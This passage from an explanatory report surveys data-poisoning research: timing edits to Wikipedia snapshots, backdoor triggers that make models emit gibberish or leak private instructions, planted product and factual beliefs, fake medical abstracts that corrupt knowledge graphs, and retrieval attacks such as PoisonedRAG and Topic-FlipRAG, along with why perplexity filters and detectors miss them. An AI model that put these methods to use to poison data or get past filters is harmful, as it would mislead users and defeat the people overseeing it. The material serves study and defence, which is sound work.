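The reversion times in this estimate come only from edits that somebody reverted, which makes them a good guide to vandalism but a poor one to subtle bias. The altered page on AGRA, the farming alliance, stayed up throughout 2025, so about 24 consecutive snapshots would have included the changes, regardless of the hour the editor made them. Frontrunning gives an attacker one chance to get a crude edit copied before someone removes it, but it is unnecessary for a subtle edit that nobody notices.

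A long-lived edit also has the advantage of appearing in more copies of the article. Training sets often contain several versions of the same Wikipedia text, because web crawls pick up copies from sites that republish it. If a false sentence stood for only 40 minutes, nearly all the copies will have the correct version, and the model will be trained on both. A slanted sentence that stood for several years will probably be in most recent copies too.

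### Defences, and what publishers do now

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the way Wikipedia makes its snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when a page will be copied. They estimate that vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average before somebody reverts it. If the copying takes 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being present when its page is copied. The 6.5% figure for the existing system is a deliberately cautious lower limit, while 10% is a rough average, so comparing them doesn't show how much protection the change would add. The change would protect less if the attacker used several accounts to restore the edit after each reversion.

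The second proposal is to copy the pages, hold the snapshot back for a while, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. In the English data, editors undid about 50% of the eventually reverted edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. A one-day delay would therefore cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth.

Neither change would do much against slant. If errors were corrected at the pace Shi and colleagues measured for citations of retracted papers, a one-day delay would catch about one in 2,000. Carlini and colleagues recognise this limit. Both defences depend on somebody noticing the bad edit, which may not happen if an attacker makes gradual changes that look valid to human reviewers.

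Wikipedia's snapshots have changed since then, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation dropped the mid-month run and began publishing a new set of files beside the old ones (*Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The foundation's record of the change describes the new files as more stable but mentions neither a random order nor a review period, and it is unclear whether the foundation has adopted either defence elsewhere. Monthly publication still halves the number of opportunities to poison a snapshot each year.

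The new files are also produced differently. The software keeps a table of all page versions, adds new edits as they happen, and exports the table, instead of visiting the pages one after another. A 2024 design document, *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*, describes daily and monthly checks of this table against Wikipedia's own database. The checks find edits that the table has missed or recorded wrongly, so they would not catch a malicious edit that was recorded correctly. Timing an attack may even have become simpler. If each export reflects the table at a single known moment, an attacker no longer needs to work out when the software will reach a particular page.

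The foundation's download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, now marks the older text files as deprecated and recommends the new ones. It also offers regularly updated copies of articles through the foundation's commercial service, so some developers can get fresher text than the monthly files contain. That text would include recent corrections, but also recent vandalism that nobody has found yet.

Publishers of image collections have gone further against a related attack. Many of these collections are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture that later users download. Six of the ten collections that Carlini and colleagues examined now include a digital fingerprint of each original file, so downloaders can discard any file that doesn't match. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher listed it. The same check on a Wikipedia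 snapshot would show that the text hasn't changed since the snapshot was taken, but it wouldn't detect any slant already in the page.

### Whether the text changes the model

A planted sentence in a training set does harm only if it affects the finished model's output. To test whether planted text has this effect, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained language models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the poisoned models, the attacker's documents supplied 0.1% of these, or 100 million tokens.

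This first stage, *pre-training*, produces a program that continues text. To see what would remain of the poison, Zhang and colleagues then turned the models into chatbots with two common kinds of *post-training* on unpoisoned data. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two answers. They tested four objectives for the poison, each in separate models.

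| What the attacker wants the chatbot to do | Needs a trigger phrase? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat its private instructions | Yes | Persisted, and larger models seemed more vulnerable |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Prefer one product, or get a fact wrong | No | Persisted as a shift towards the attacker's choice |

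The paper uses the term *belief manipulation* for changing a model's product preferences and factual claims. This comes closest to subtle bias because it can affect anyone who asks about the subject. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and picked a favourite in each pair at random. They added 50 factual comparisons and always promoted the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each pair, another model wrote 50 questions, each with one answer supporting each side. The poisoned documents contained 40 of these questions with the attacker's preferred answers, and the researchers kept the other ten for testing.

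The test compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two prepared answers. After both kinds of post-training, the poisoned models still favored the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, on both products and facts. The paper reports the size of the increase only in bar charts, whose scale ends at 25 percentage points. After all the later training, a 7-billion-parameter model also generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave the wrong area for each state.

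These results are good evidence that turning a model into a chatbot doesn't reliably remove a falsehood learned in pre-training. This is plausible because the later training mostly teaches a model how to answer and probably contains very little about Mont Blanc. The pre-training data presumably also included many correct statements about famous mountains, but they were not enough to cancel the poison.

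The evidence is much weaker for the kind of edit that Portland's contractors allegedly made. Every poisoned document was a short conversation in which a user asked for a comparison and an assistant openly favoured one side. Wikipedia's volunteers would delete such a conversation from an article at once. The experiment didn't test deleting an evaluation, softening a verb or moving a paragraph down the page, so the results can't show whether a model would learn anything from such changes.

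The dose was also large. If the 100 million tokens were spread evenly, each of the 100 comparisons got about a million, but each had only 40 different questions. The training data must therefore have repeated these short conversations many times, probably hundreds. Developers routinely remove duplicate text before training, which might have eliminated much of the poison. Zhang and colleagues expect their belief documents to pass most filters because they are ordinary English, and that may be true if an attacker varies the wording.

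Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could supply 0.1% of a real training set. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the collection from which they drew their training text. Applying the 6.5% estimate to that share, they calculate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole collection. To reach that maximum, the attacker would have to try to edit every article in the encyclopedia, and each successful edit would have to replace the article's entire text, so a quiet campaign could not come close to it.

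The models were also weak because the researchers, to save money, gave them only about 5% of a full training run. The largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, against 63% for the fully trained version. Larger models leaked private instructions more, but the researchers saw no other clear pattern with size, so their results give little basis for predicting how the far larger models of 2026 would respond.

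### Why 250 documents can be enough for gibberish

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so a fixed percentage of poison was also a fixed quantity. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated percentage from quantity by varying the amount of clean text. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They increased the clean text in proportion to model size, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

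Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although in the 13-billion-parameter model they made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The same held when the researchers taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they poisoned the fine-tuning of finished models. In one of the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

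Larger training sets apparently don't dilute the poison in this kind of attack, though developers had some reason to hope they would. An attacker needs about the same number of documents however large the training set is, and a larger set offers more places to put them.

The trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the training data, so no clean document contradicts what the 250 poisoned documents teach about it, however much clean text is added. This doesn't show that 250 documents can change what a model learns about a country or a company, because clean documents discuss those subjects too. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a training set discuss whether a certain dam did harm, and an attacker adds 250 that deny it, making up 20% of the total. In a training set 20 times as large, with 20,000 such documents, the same 250 would make up about 1.2%. If what a model learns depends on the balance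 of documents in its training data, the number the attacker needs would grow with the training set, though neither study tested this.

Gibberish is also easy to learn, since any random output will do. To learn a preference, a model has to connect many differently worded questions with the same side. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the objective matters. With the same 0.1% of poison, the trigger for gibberish worked almost perfectly, the beliefs shifted only part of the way, and the models failed to learn to comply with harmful requests even before safety training. Gibberish persisted when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001%. They did not test beliefs below 0.1%, an amount that included more than 200 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

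Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their triggers would survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They cite an earlier experiment closer to bias, in which Wan and colleagues used about 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. But that attack targeted the fine-tuning data, which outsiders normally have much less access to than the public web.

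The result may be more relevant to obscure subjects than to famous ones. Thousands of pages give the height of Mount Everest, but a regional dam or a small foundation may appear in only a handful of documents, most of them copied from Wikipedia. Such a subject resembles a trigger phrase because there is little clean text to counter the attacker's version. Slanted edits to the least-watched Wikipedia pages could therefore have the best chance of influencing a trained model. This is a guess based on how the experiments work, but a researcher could test it fairly easily by inventing a dam and varying the number of accurate and slanted documents about it.

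### Preferences in data that looks harmless

Careful readers of training data may miss a preference that a model will learn from it. In the *subliminal learning* experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, which made no mention of cats, and it sometimes came to prefer cats too. The effect appeared reliably in some of OpenAI's models and also in a smaller open one, and other researchers later found it in one of Google's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect may be a much smaller concern for models that developers train in full. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company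 doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. All these experiments used model-generated text for fine-tuning, so they are not evidence that a human editor could hide a preference in an encyclopedia article.

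## False claims in medical literature and knowledge graphs

Zhang and colleagues shifted models' beliefs with short, repetitive conversations that editors would remove from an encyclopedia. A false claim in the form of a medical article is harder to spot because it resembles the genuine articles around it. Researchers have tested such attacks on training data, on a knowledge graph that software builds from the literature, and on retrieval databases. They planted false or irrelevant statements, so their results are only indirect evidence about slant, but they do show how little planted text an attack can need and how much the usual checks miss.

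### One training token in 100,000

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training set, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write fake medical articles, which cost less than $100 for 50,000. According to NYU Langone, the hospital group behind the research, one fabricated study concerned the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

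The team then mixed these articles into the training data for its own language models. The first set had one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 31 billion tokens. Fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' tokens. Larger models, with 4 billion parameters and about 105 billion training tokens, were given much smaller shares of fake articles, including 0.001%. At that level, 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation replaced about a million tokens and cost $5 to generate, according to a passage from the paper that Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes.

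These models had not been trained as chatbots, so the researchers gave them unfinished phrases about a medical concept, such as its risks or treatment, to complete. People then read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether each could cause harm. With 0.001% poison, the smallest dose, harmful content rose by 4.8%. Babatunde Carew, who summarised the study for physicians, gives a *P* value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time if the poison had no effect. This evidence is suggestive and comes from a single training set. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* quotes another passage from the paper, which reports that in tests with larger doses, harm also rose on medical concepts that the fake articles did not target.

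Alber and colleagues' share of poison was a hundredth of the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used, but the amount of poison per subject was similar. Zhang and colleagues used an average of about a million tokens for each comparison, and Alber and colleagues used about as many on vaccines alone. This fits the guess that the effect of poison depends mainly on how much of it there is relative to clean text on the same subject.

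Three common remedies did not significantly reduce the harm. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant abstracts from PubMed (the main public index of biomedical research), and fine-tuned a poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions with answers. This is weak evidence against the remedies, because a model without chatbot training is bad at following instructions and using supplied documents, and the PubMed test used only nine different abstracts.

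### Why the benchmarks stayed level

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard tests, or *benchmarks*. These included five sets of multiple-choice medical questions, such as MedQA, which comes from medical board exams.

A benchmark score is an average over many subjects. If *n* of its *N* questions concern the poisoned subject, and accuracy on those questions falls by *d*, the whole score falls by

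$$\Delta = \frac{n}{N}\, d$$

The researchers used 1,273 MedQA questions. If ten of them were about vaccines, and poisoning took a model from ten correct answers to none, its score would fall by 0.8 percentage points. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the margin of error on a test of this length is about 2.7 points either way, so the test could not distinguish even this complete failure on vaccines from chance variation. A more realistic fall, from six correct answers to three, would lower the score by a quarter of a point.

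Reporting the score for each subject separately doesn't help much, because a drop from six to three correct answers out of ten can easily happen by chance. An auditor would need hundreds of questions about vaccines, and would first have to suspect that claims about vaccines had been poisoned.

The exam questions are multiple choice, while the human reviewers read free text. A model could pick the right option about a vaccine's schedule and still invent dangers when writing about its side effects. Models this small may also do little better than guessing on board exams, in which case poisoning could not lower their scores much.

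Other kinds of tampering have also left test scores intact. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false biomedical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without reducing its performance on other biomedical tasks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuning on poisoned examples changed models' recommendations while their scores on three medical benchmarks stayed level. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), which offers guidance for hospitals, warns against using benchmarks as the main sign that a model is safe. It recommends testing for planted misinformation and checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases.

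### From one abstract to a higher rank

Alber and colleagues classed PubMed as a "stable" part of The Pile because people vet what goes into it. Yang, Xu and colleagues had earlier tested what could happen if a fake paper got in anyway. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), they added one machine-written abstract to 3,818,528 real ones and measured the effect on a knowledge graph of drugs, diseases and genes. Scientists use such graphs to look for existing drugs that might treat a disease.

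The graph-building software first finds the names of drugs, diseases and genes in each abstract. When two names occur in one sentence, it works out the sentence's grammar and extracts the shortest chain of words connecting them. It then uses a table to match the chain to a relation, so that "patients with X received Y" might count as treatment. If different sentences imply different relations between the same pair, the software chooses the one implied by the majority. A single planted sentence can therefore determine the relation between a drug and a disease that no paper has connected before.

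The extraction software doesn't assess whether a trial took place or was well conducted. To test extraction alone, the researchers took 2,000 unconnected pairs and inserted the names of each pair into a real abstract about something else. Four extraction programs each accepted at least 30% of the false links. Even when the researchers replaced 60% of the words at random, which left the text close to nonsense, the programs still accepted at least 20%.

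A new link then affects the ranking of drugs. Reasoning software gives every drug, disease and relation an embedding, and scores how plausible a link is. In the simplest of the three methods that the researchers tested, the score for drug *u*, relation *r* and disease *v* is

$$s(u,r,v) = \sum_i u_i\, r_i\, v_i$$

Training adjusts the embeddings until links in the graph score higher than absent links. Suppose a drug at (1, 2), a relation at (1, 1) and a disease at (2, 1) together score 4. If someone adds a false link between the drug and the disease, training might move the drug to (2, 2), raising the score to 6. The drug then ranks above rival drugs that score 5, even though nothing about them has changed.

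In the real graph, which contained 16,468 drugs, one false link between a drug and a disease was often enough to move a promoted drug into the top ten for the chosen disease. The share of promoted drugs in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and 48.2% ranked first after the change.

A direct link between an obscure drug-disease pair might look suspicious, so the researchers' system, Scorpius, searched for a link that would raise the drug's rank and also look plausible beside the rest of the graph, such as one between two neighbours of the drug and the disease. ChatGPT wrote an abstract stating the link, and a biomedical language model reworded it. The test covered 400 pairs, matching each of the 80 drugs that appear most often in the literature with five random diseases. Adding one abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten for 71.3% of the pairs. Rare and new drugs were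 even more vulnerable, perhaps because they have fewer genuine links to constrain their embeddings.

The defences in the experiment had serious weaknesses. The strictest setting of a filter that discarded implausible links greatly weakened the attack, but it also discarded many genuine links and made the graph less useful. When GPT-4 screened the abstracts on its strict setting, it let through 78.2% of the malicious ones. Human evaluators also had trouble telling the malicious abstracts from real ones.

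The researchers added the fake abstract directly to the collection, so the results don't show how often one would get past a journal's reviewers. It would be easier to get one onto a preprint server, which publishes papers before peer review. A graph built from preprints was also easier to poison than one built from reviewed papers with the same number of drugs, diseases and genes. Yang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of reviewed papers, but they didn't match the number of links between the entries. If the preprint graph had fewer links, that could explain some of the difference. Larger graphs were harder to poison, though poisoning still had a strong effect on one with 120,000 entries when the filter was lenient.

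### Later attacks on graphs built from text

The extraction programs in that experiment date from 2018 to 2022. Many newer systems use a design called *GraphRAG*, in which a language model builds the graph from documents and another model answers questions using the graph and summaries of its parts. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) found that attacks designed for ordinary retrieval worked much less well against this design, but that an attack designed for the graph succeeded using only text added to the collection.

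Small changes to existing text can also work. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), altering less than 0.05% of a corpus cut the accuracy of the system's answers from 95% to 50%. The edits read naturally, and current defences did not detect them. A drop that large would show up on any benchmark, so it is closer to sabotage than to subtle bias. The paper's second attack, which changed chosen answers in more than 93% of attempts, would be more useful to a patient attacker.

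*KEPo* (2026) addresses the problem that a planted claim usually contradicts genuine ones. Its false texts state the true fact but present it as old knowledge that a newer finding has replaced, and models tended to favour the "update". This framing also gives the model a reason to discount any correct sources it retrieves. The method may be especially effective in medicine, where guidelines do change and a careful system should favour the newest evidence.

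### Poisoned documents in medical retrieval

A retrieval database doesn't use a knowledge graph, so an attacker only needs to get a document ranked near the top of the results for a question. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation Within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily this happens in medicine. It covered 225 set-ups, combining three collections (textbooks, a clinical reference work and about two million PubMed abstracts) with three encoders, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted text.

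Each poisoned document consisted of an expected question followed by the planted text. An attempt succeeded if this document was among the two best matches for the question. Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. In a smaller set of tests, GPT-4 reworded the questions so that the attacker no longer had their exact text, and success rates ranged from 52% to 98%.

The explanation lies in how the encoders combine texts. These systems compare embeddings by the inner product, which is the top half of the cosine formula, without dividing by the lengths. Xian and colleagues found that adding unrelated text *p* to a question *q* moves the embedding mostly at right angles to the question:

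$$f(q \oplus p) \approx f(q) + v, \qquad f(q) \cdot v \approx 0$$

Here *f* is the encoder and ⊕ means that one text follows the other. Movement at right angles leaves the inner product almost unchanged, so the poisoned document matches the question nearly as well as the question matches itself. Genuine documents match much less closely. With one encoder and one set of exam questions, the question's inner product with itself averaged 3.49, while the five best textbook passages averaged 0.98. A good textbook answers a question without repeating it, which lowers its inner product with the question.

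The experiment measured only whether the planted documents reached the model, and most of them would have had little effect if they did. They included a fictional student's phone number and claims about novelists, although one of the five kinds was invented diagnostic information. A doctor who opened such a document would also see at once that something was wrong. Later studies have looked at effects on answers and at systems that retrieve medical images. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes several of these studies.

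Xian and colleagues also built a detector. The operator first collects clean documents for the questions that need protection and calculates the average of their embeddings, *μ*. Each new document *X* then gets a score based on the Mahalanobis distance:

$$s(X) = (X-\mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (X-\mu)$$

The matrix Σ describes how much the clean documents vary in each direction. Dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean documents hardly vary. Poisoned documents deviate in those directions because they contain a whole question. The detector caught over 98% of them in most set-ups, whereas a simpler check on the length of the embedding usually caught fewer than half.

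The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of the clean documents would exceed it. The detector's *false positive rate*, the share of clean items it wrongly flags, is therefore roughly 5%. If an operator applied the detector to two million abstracts, 100 of them poisoned, it would flag about 98 of the poisoned abstracts and 100,000 clean ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are poisoned, would be about one in 1,000. Checking only new documents on a few protected subjects would make the workload manageable.

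The detector probably wouldn't catch subtle bias. An ordinary article with one softened paragraph doesn't contain a copied question, so its embedding should lie among those of the clean articles.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues took a different approach and checked the model's output, which works however the error got in. As a reference they used BIOS, a biomedical knowledge graph, trimmed to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 links. The screen has four steps:

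1. GPT-4 reads a passage and extracts its medical claims as *triplets*, each made of a starting concept, a relation and a target, such as "aspirin / treats / headache".
2. An encoder trained on PubMed searches matches each part to the closest entry in the graph, so that "lung cancer" finds "lung carcinoma". Exact matches take priority.
3. The program looks for the matched triplet in the graph. If it is there, the claim passes, and if not, the program treats the claim as false.
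4. For a negative claim the program reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no link saying that it does.

The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that it also flagged more than half of the harmless passages. If a share *h* of the test passages was harmful, the screen missed 0.081*h* and raised false alarms on 0.919*h* × (1/0.803 − 1), or about 0.225*h*. Together these errors must equal the 21.9% of passages it got wrong, so *h* was about 71%. The false alarms then come to 16% of all passages, or about 56% of the harmless ones.

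That rate makes the headline figures much less impressive. So many of the test passages were harmful that a program that flagged everything would have scored 83% on F1, a measure that combines detection and precision. The screen scored 85.7%. In ordinary use, harmful passages should be far rarer. If 50 in 1,000 were harmful, the screen would flag about 46 of them along with about 540 harmless ones, and only 8% of its warnings would be right. A hospital could still use it to decide which answers a person should read first, but probably not to block answers automatically.

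Many of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, because the program treats a missing link as evidence that a claim is false. UMLS, a large medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health, was an extreme case. It has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. When the researchers used UMLS as the reference, the screen recognised only about 11% of the harmless claims as harmless.

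### When the reference is poisoned too

Software compiled BIOS from PubMed abstracts and from PubMed Central, an archive of full papers. Yang, Xu and colleagues built their graph from Medline, the main part of PubMed, and showed that one fake abstract could add a false link to the graph. The same attack on BIOS could make the screen approve a false claim.

The Pile, a dataset used to train language models, also contains PubMed abstracts and PubMed Central articles. The same planted papers could therefore train a model to claim that a drug treats a disease and create the knowledge graph link that confirms the claim. Checking the model against the graph is useful only if the two tend to make different mistakes, which is less likely when they share a source.

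No known experiment has tested this, and it might be harder than the ranking attack. Scorpius can raise a drug's rank through a neighbouring link, but the screen checks for the exact claim, so the attacker would need the direct link, which is more conspicuous. BIOS also uses different extraction software, so the success rates from one graph may not apply to the other.

The operator of a graph could require several independent papers for each link, which would stop a single abstract from adding a false one but would also exclude many new findings. Using an older snapshot of the graph would exclude recent attacks, but also recent medical findings. Either choice would add to the false alarms. A measure with fewer drawbacks is to store each link's *provenance*, the record of where it came from. If a journal retracts a paper, the operator can find and remove the links that depend on it, and a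 reviewer can see when an important claim rests on one preprint.

Even a perfect graph would miss many kinds of slant. A graph might correctly record three facts about a hypothetical drug, Veltarin: it may treat migraine, it may cause liver damage, and pregnant women should not take it.

| What an answer states about Veltarin | Result of the screen | What the screen misses |
|---|---|---|
| It treats asthma | Flags the claim | Nothing, unless the discovery is newer than the graph |
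| It treats migraine, with no mention of pregnancy | Passes | The missing warning |
| It may cause liver damage "in very rare cases", when the true rate is one in 12 | Passes | The false frequency |
| Five sentences on relief from migraine, then half a sentence on the liver | Passes | The emphasis |

The third answer contains an outright falsehood, but a link that records only "may cause" doesn't include a number. Adding rates and doses to the graph would fix this where good figures exist.

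Omission is harder to fix. A program could list every link for Veltarin and report the ones that an answer leaves out, but a useful short answer leaves out most of what is known about a drug, so someone would have to decide which facts it must include. Doctors could probably agree on a few serious warnings, such as the one about pregnancy, but they would find it much harder to agree on how much an answer should say about the liver.

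## Documents rewritten to change the opinion in an answer

Research on attacks that slant a retrieval system's answers grew out of a cruder kind, which plants a false answer to a single question.

### A false answer to one question

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can add a few passages to a database but can't read its other contents or query the model. The attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a wrong answer, such as Tim Cook of Apple. Each planted passage must rank among the top *k* passages for the question (the *retrieval condition*) and lead the model to give the wrong answer when it is the only passage provided (the *generation condition*).

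These conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but it contains no answer, while fluent false news may rank too low to reach the model. The researchers therefore put the question in front of about 30 words of false news. They tested this on 100 factual questions with a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, planting five passages per question. The question alone almost always reached the model but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. The false news alone succeeded for 69% of the questions, and the combination for 97%. In a database of 8,841,823 web passages, the combination succeeded for 91%.

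The system gave the model five passages per question, and on average 96% of them were the attacker's, so the model rarely had much genuine evidence against the false claim. The attack may not need such a large share. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a version limited to one poisoned passage per question, which outperformed existing attacks in the paper's experiments.

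Zou and colleagues found that paraphrasing and a filter for unnatural text gave too little protection. A later detector for medical databases, by Xian and colleagues, relies on the copied question, which these passages also contain. *RevPRAG* (2024) checks the model's internal activity for signs of poisoning. *Bias Amplification in RAG*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes other defences that remove suspicious documents or have the model answer from each document separately. Separate answers don't help if all five documents contain the same lie, and removal has to be thorough because one remaining false passage may be enough to change the answer.

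Even if all these defences fail, a reader can refute the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI with one reliable source. This doesn't work when the attacker wants to change an opinion.

### From one question to a whole topic

In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who edits documents already in the database to make the answers to dozens of related questions lean the same way. The attacker doesn't know how the retrieval software or the model works internally, but can ask the system questions and see which documents it used.

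The chosen documents already support the attacker's side but rank too low to reach the model. The attack therefore raises their ranking in two stages without changing the opinion they express.

In the first stage, a language model lists the main points raised in questions about the topic and finds the ones that the document neglects. It then rewrites the document to include them by swapping words, recasting sentences and inserting short phrases. Suppose a document praises the Halvery Dam for its electricity, and people also ask about floods, fishing and resettlement. The rewritten document would mention all of these in terms that favour the dam, so it would match questions that the original did not. The software rejects versions that change more than about a fifth of the text or stray too far from its meaning. It keeps the version that a public ranking model scores as most relevant to all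 the questions.

The researchers had to enforce the chosen stance at every step because the rewritten documents otherwise drifted towards neutral. They attribute this drift to the language model's own leanings.

The second stage adds a string of ten tokens to the document. Software chooses the tokens that most increase the document's relevance score for all the questions at once, using the public ranking model as a stand-in for the unknown retrieval software. Because it chooses them mainly for their effect on the score, the string may not make much sense to a reader.

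For the main tests, Gong and colleagues took documents from ProCon.org, a website that sets out arguments for and against disputed proposals. The documents covered more than 80 topics in health and environment, government and politics, education, and society and culture. GPT-4o wrote 40 questions per topic, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. They edited the five lowest-ranked documents for each side of each topic. They tested three retrieval models (Contriever, ANCE and DPR) and two small open language models (Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5). The language models received three documents per question.

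### How far the answers moved

The attack changed which documents reached the language models. With Contriever, the share of the top three retrieved documents that took the attacker's side rose by 26 percentage points when the attacker aimed for opposition and by 22 when the attacker aimed for support. With the other two retrieval models, the share rose by 16 to 21 points.

To measure the effect on answers, a larger Qwen model scored each one as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2). The researchers then calculated the average change between the original score *s* and the score *s′* after the attack:

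$$\text{ASV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert s'_i - s_i \rvert$$

This *average stance variation* was about 0.5 with Contriever, the figure the paper emphasises. But it was about 0.24 even with a clean database, because the models were set to vary their wording, and on disputed topics their stance varied too. The attack therefore added about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 2, equivalent to 25 in every 100 answers moving one step, such as from neutral to supporting. With ANCE and DPR, it added between 0.18 and 0.23.

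The formula also ignores direction, so an answer that moves away from the attacker's side counts as much as one that moves towards it. Given the change in rankings, most of the extra movement was probably towards the attacker's side. On one example topic, whether binge-watching is good for you, mixed answers became mostly supportive or mostly opposing, as intended. A signed average, like the one Yang and colleagues used, would have been better evidence. *FlippedRAG* (2025), the same group's earlier attack on single questions, reports a directional shift averaging 50% across four subject areas.

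In a separate test, Gong and colleagues removed each stage in turn to see how much it contributed.

| Version of the attack | Top-three places held by the attacker's side | Added stance change, Llama 3.1 | Added stance change, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | – | – |
| Rewriting only | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Ten-token string only | 59.4% | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Both | 70.2% | 0.37 | 0.32 |

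Rewriting is the only part of the attack that an editor could easily pass off as ordinary work, and alone it had less than half the effect of the full attack. An attacker might do better with documents that already rank well. With both stages, editing the five most relevant documents instead of the five least relevant raised the attacker's share to 79.2% and the added change for Llama to 0.44. The researchers didn't report the effect of rewriting alone on those documents.

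### Fifty-four readers

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the altered answers influenced people. They divided 54 college students into two equal groups, one using a question-answering system with clean documents and the other a poisoned version. The students, who didn't know the purpose of the study, asked the system three rounds of questions on each of two topics. The poisoned documents favoured becoming vegetarian and opposed colonising space. The students then rated their own views on a seven-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

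| Topic | Attacker's side | Average rating, clean group | Average rating, poisoned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people become vegetarian? | Support | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Should humans colonise space? | Opposition | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Each difference is about one step on the seven-point scale, which is a lot for three rounds of questions. But the groups were small, and if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% margin of error on each difference would be about 0.16, roughly as large as the effects. Both differences went in the intended direction, and the two directions were opposite, so a general tendency of one group to agree more can't explain them. However, the students gave their ratings only after using the system, so the groups could have held different views from the start. The experiment also doesn't show how long any change of mind would last.

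### Why filters for unnatural text miss fluent rewriting

Many filters rely on *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens, its logarithm is

$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token *w*, given the tokens before it. Random characters have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Gong and colleagues scored their documents with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the scores of clean and poisoned documents overlapped heavily. A threshold strict enough to catch the attack would therefore also flag many clean documents.

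The formula takes an average, which is part of the explanation. Suppose a document has 200 tokens, and each ordinary token adds 3.5 to the sum while each of the string's ten tokens adds 9. The string raises the average from 3.5 to about 3.8, and two unaltered documents can easily differ by more than that. A filter that scored ten tokens at a time might find the string.

A perplexity filter would miss the rewriting because a language model wrote the new phrases, and language models tend to choose words to which other language models assign a high probability. The filter would classify this text as clean, and might even rate it above a human author's clumsier prose. Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, and a one-sided sentence can use ordinary wording. Copying a question to the front of a document, as in *PoisonedRAG*, hardly changed the scores either, since a question is normal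 English.

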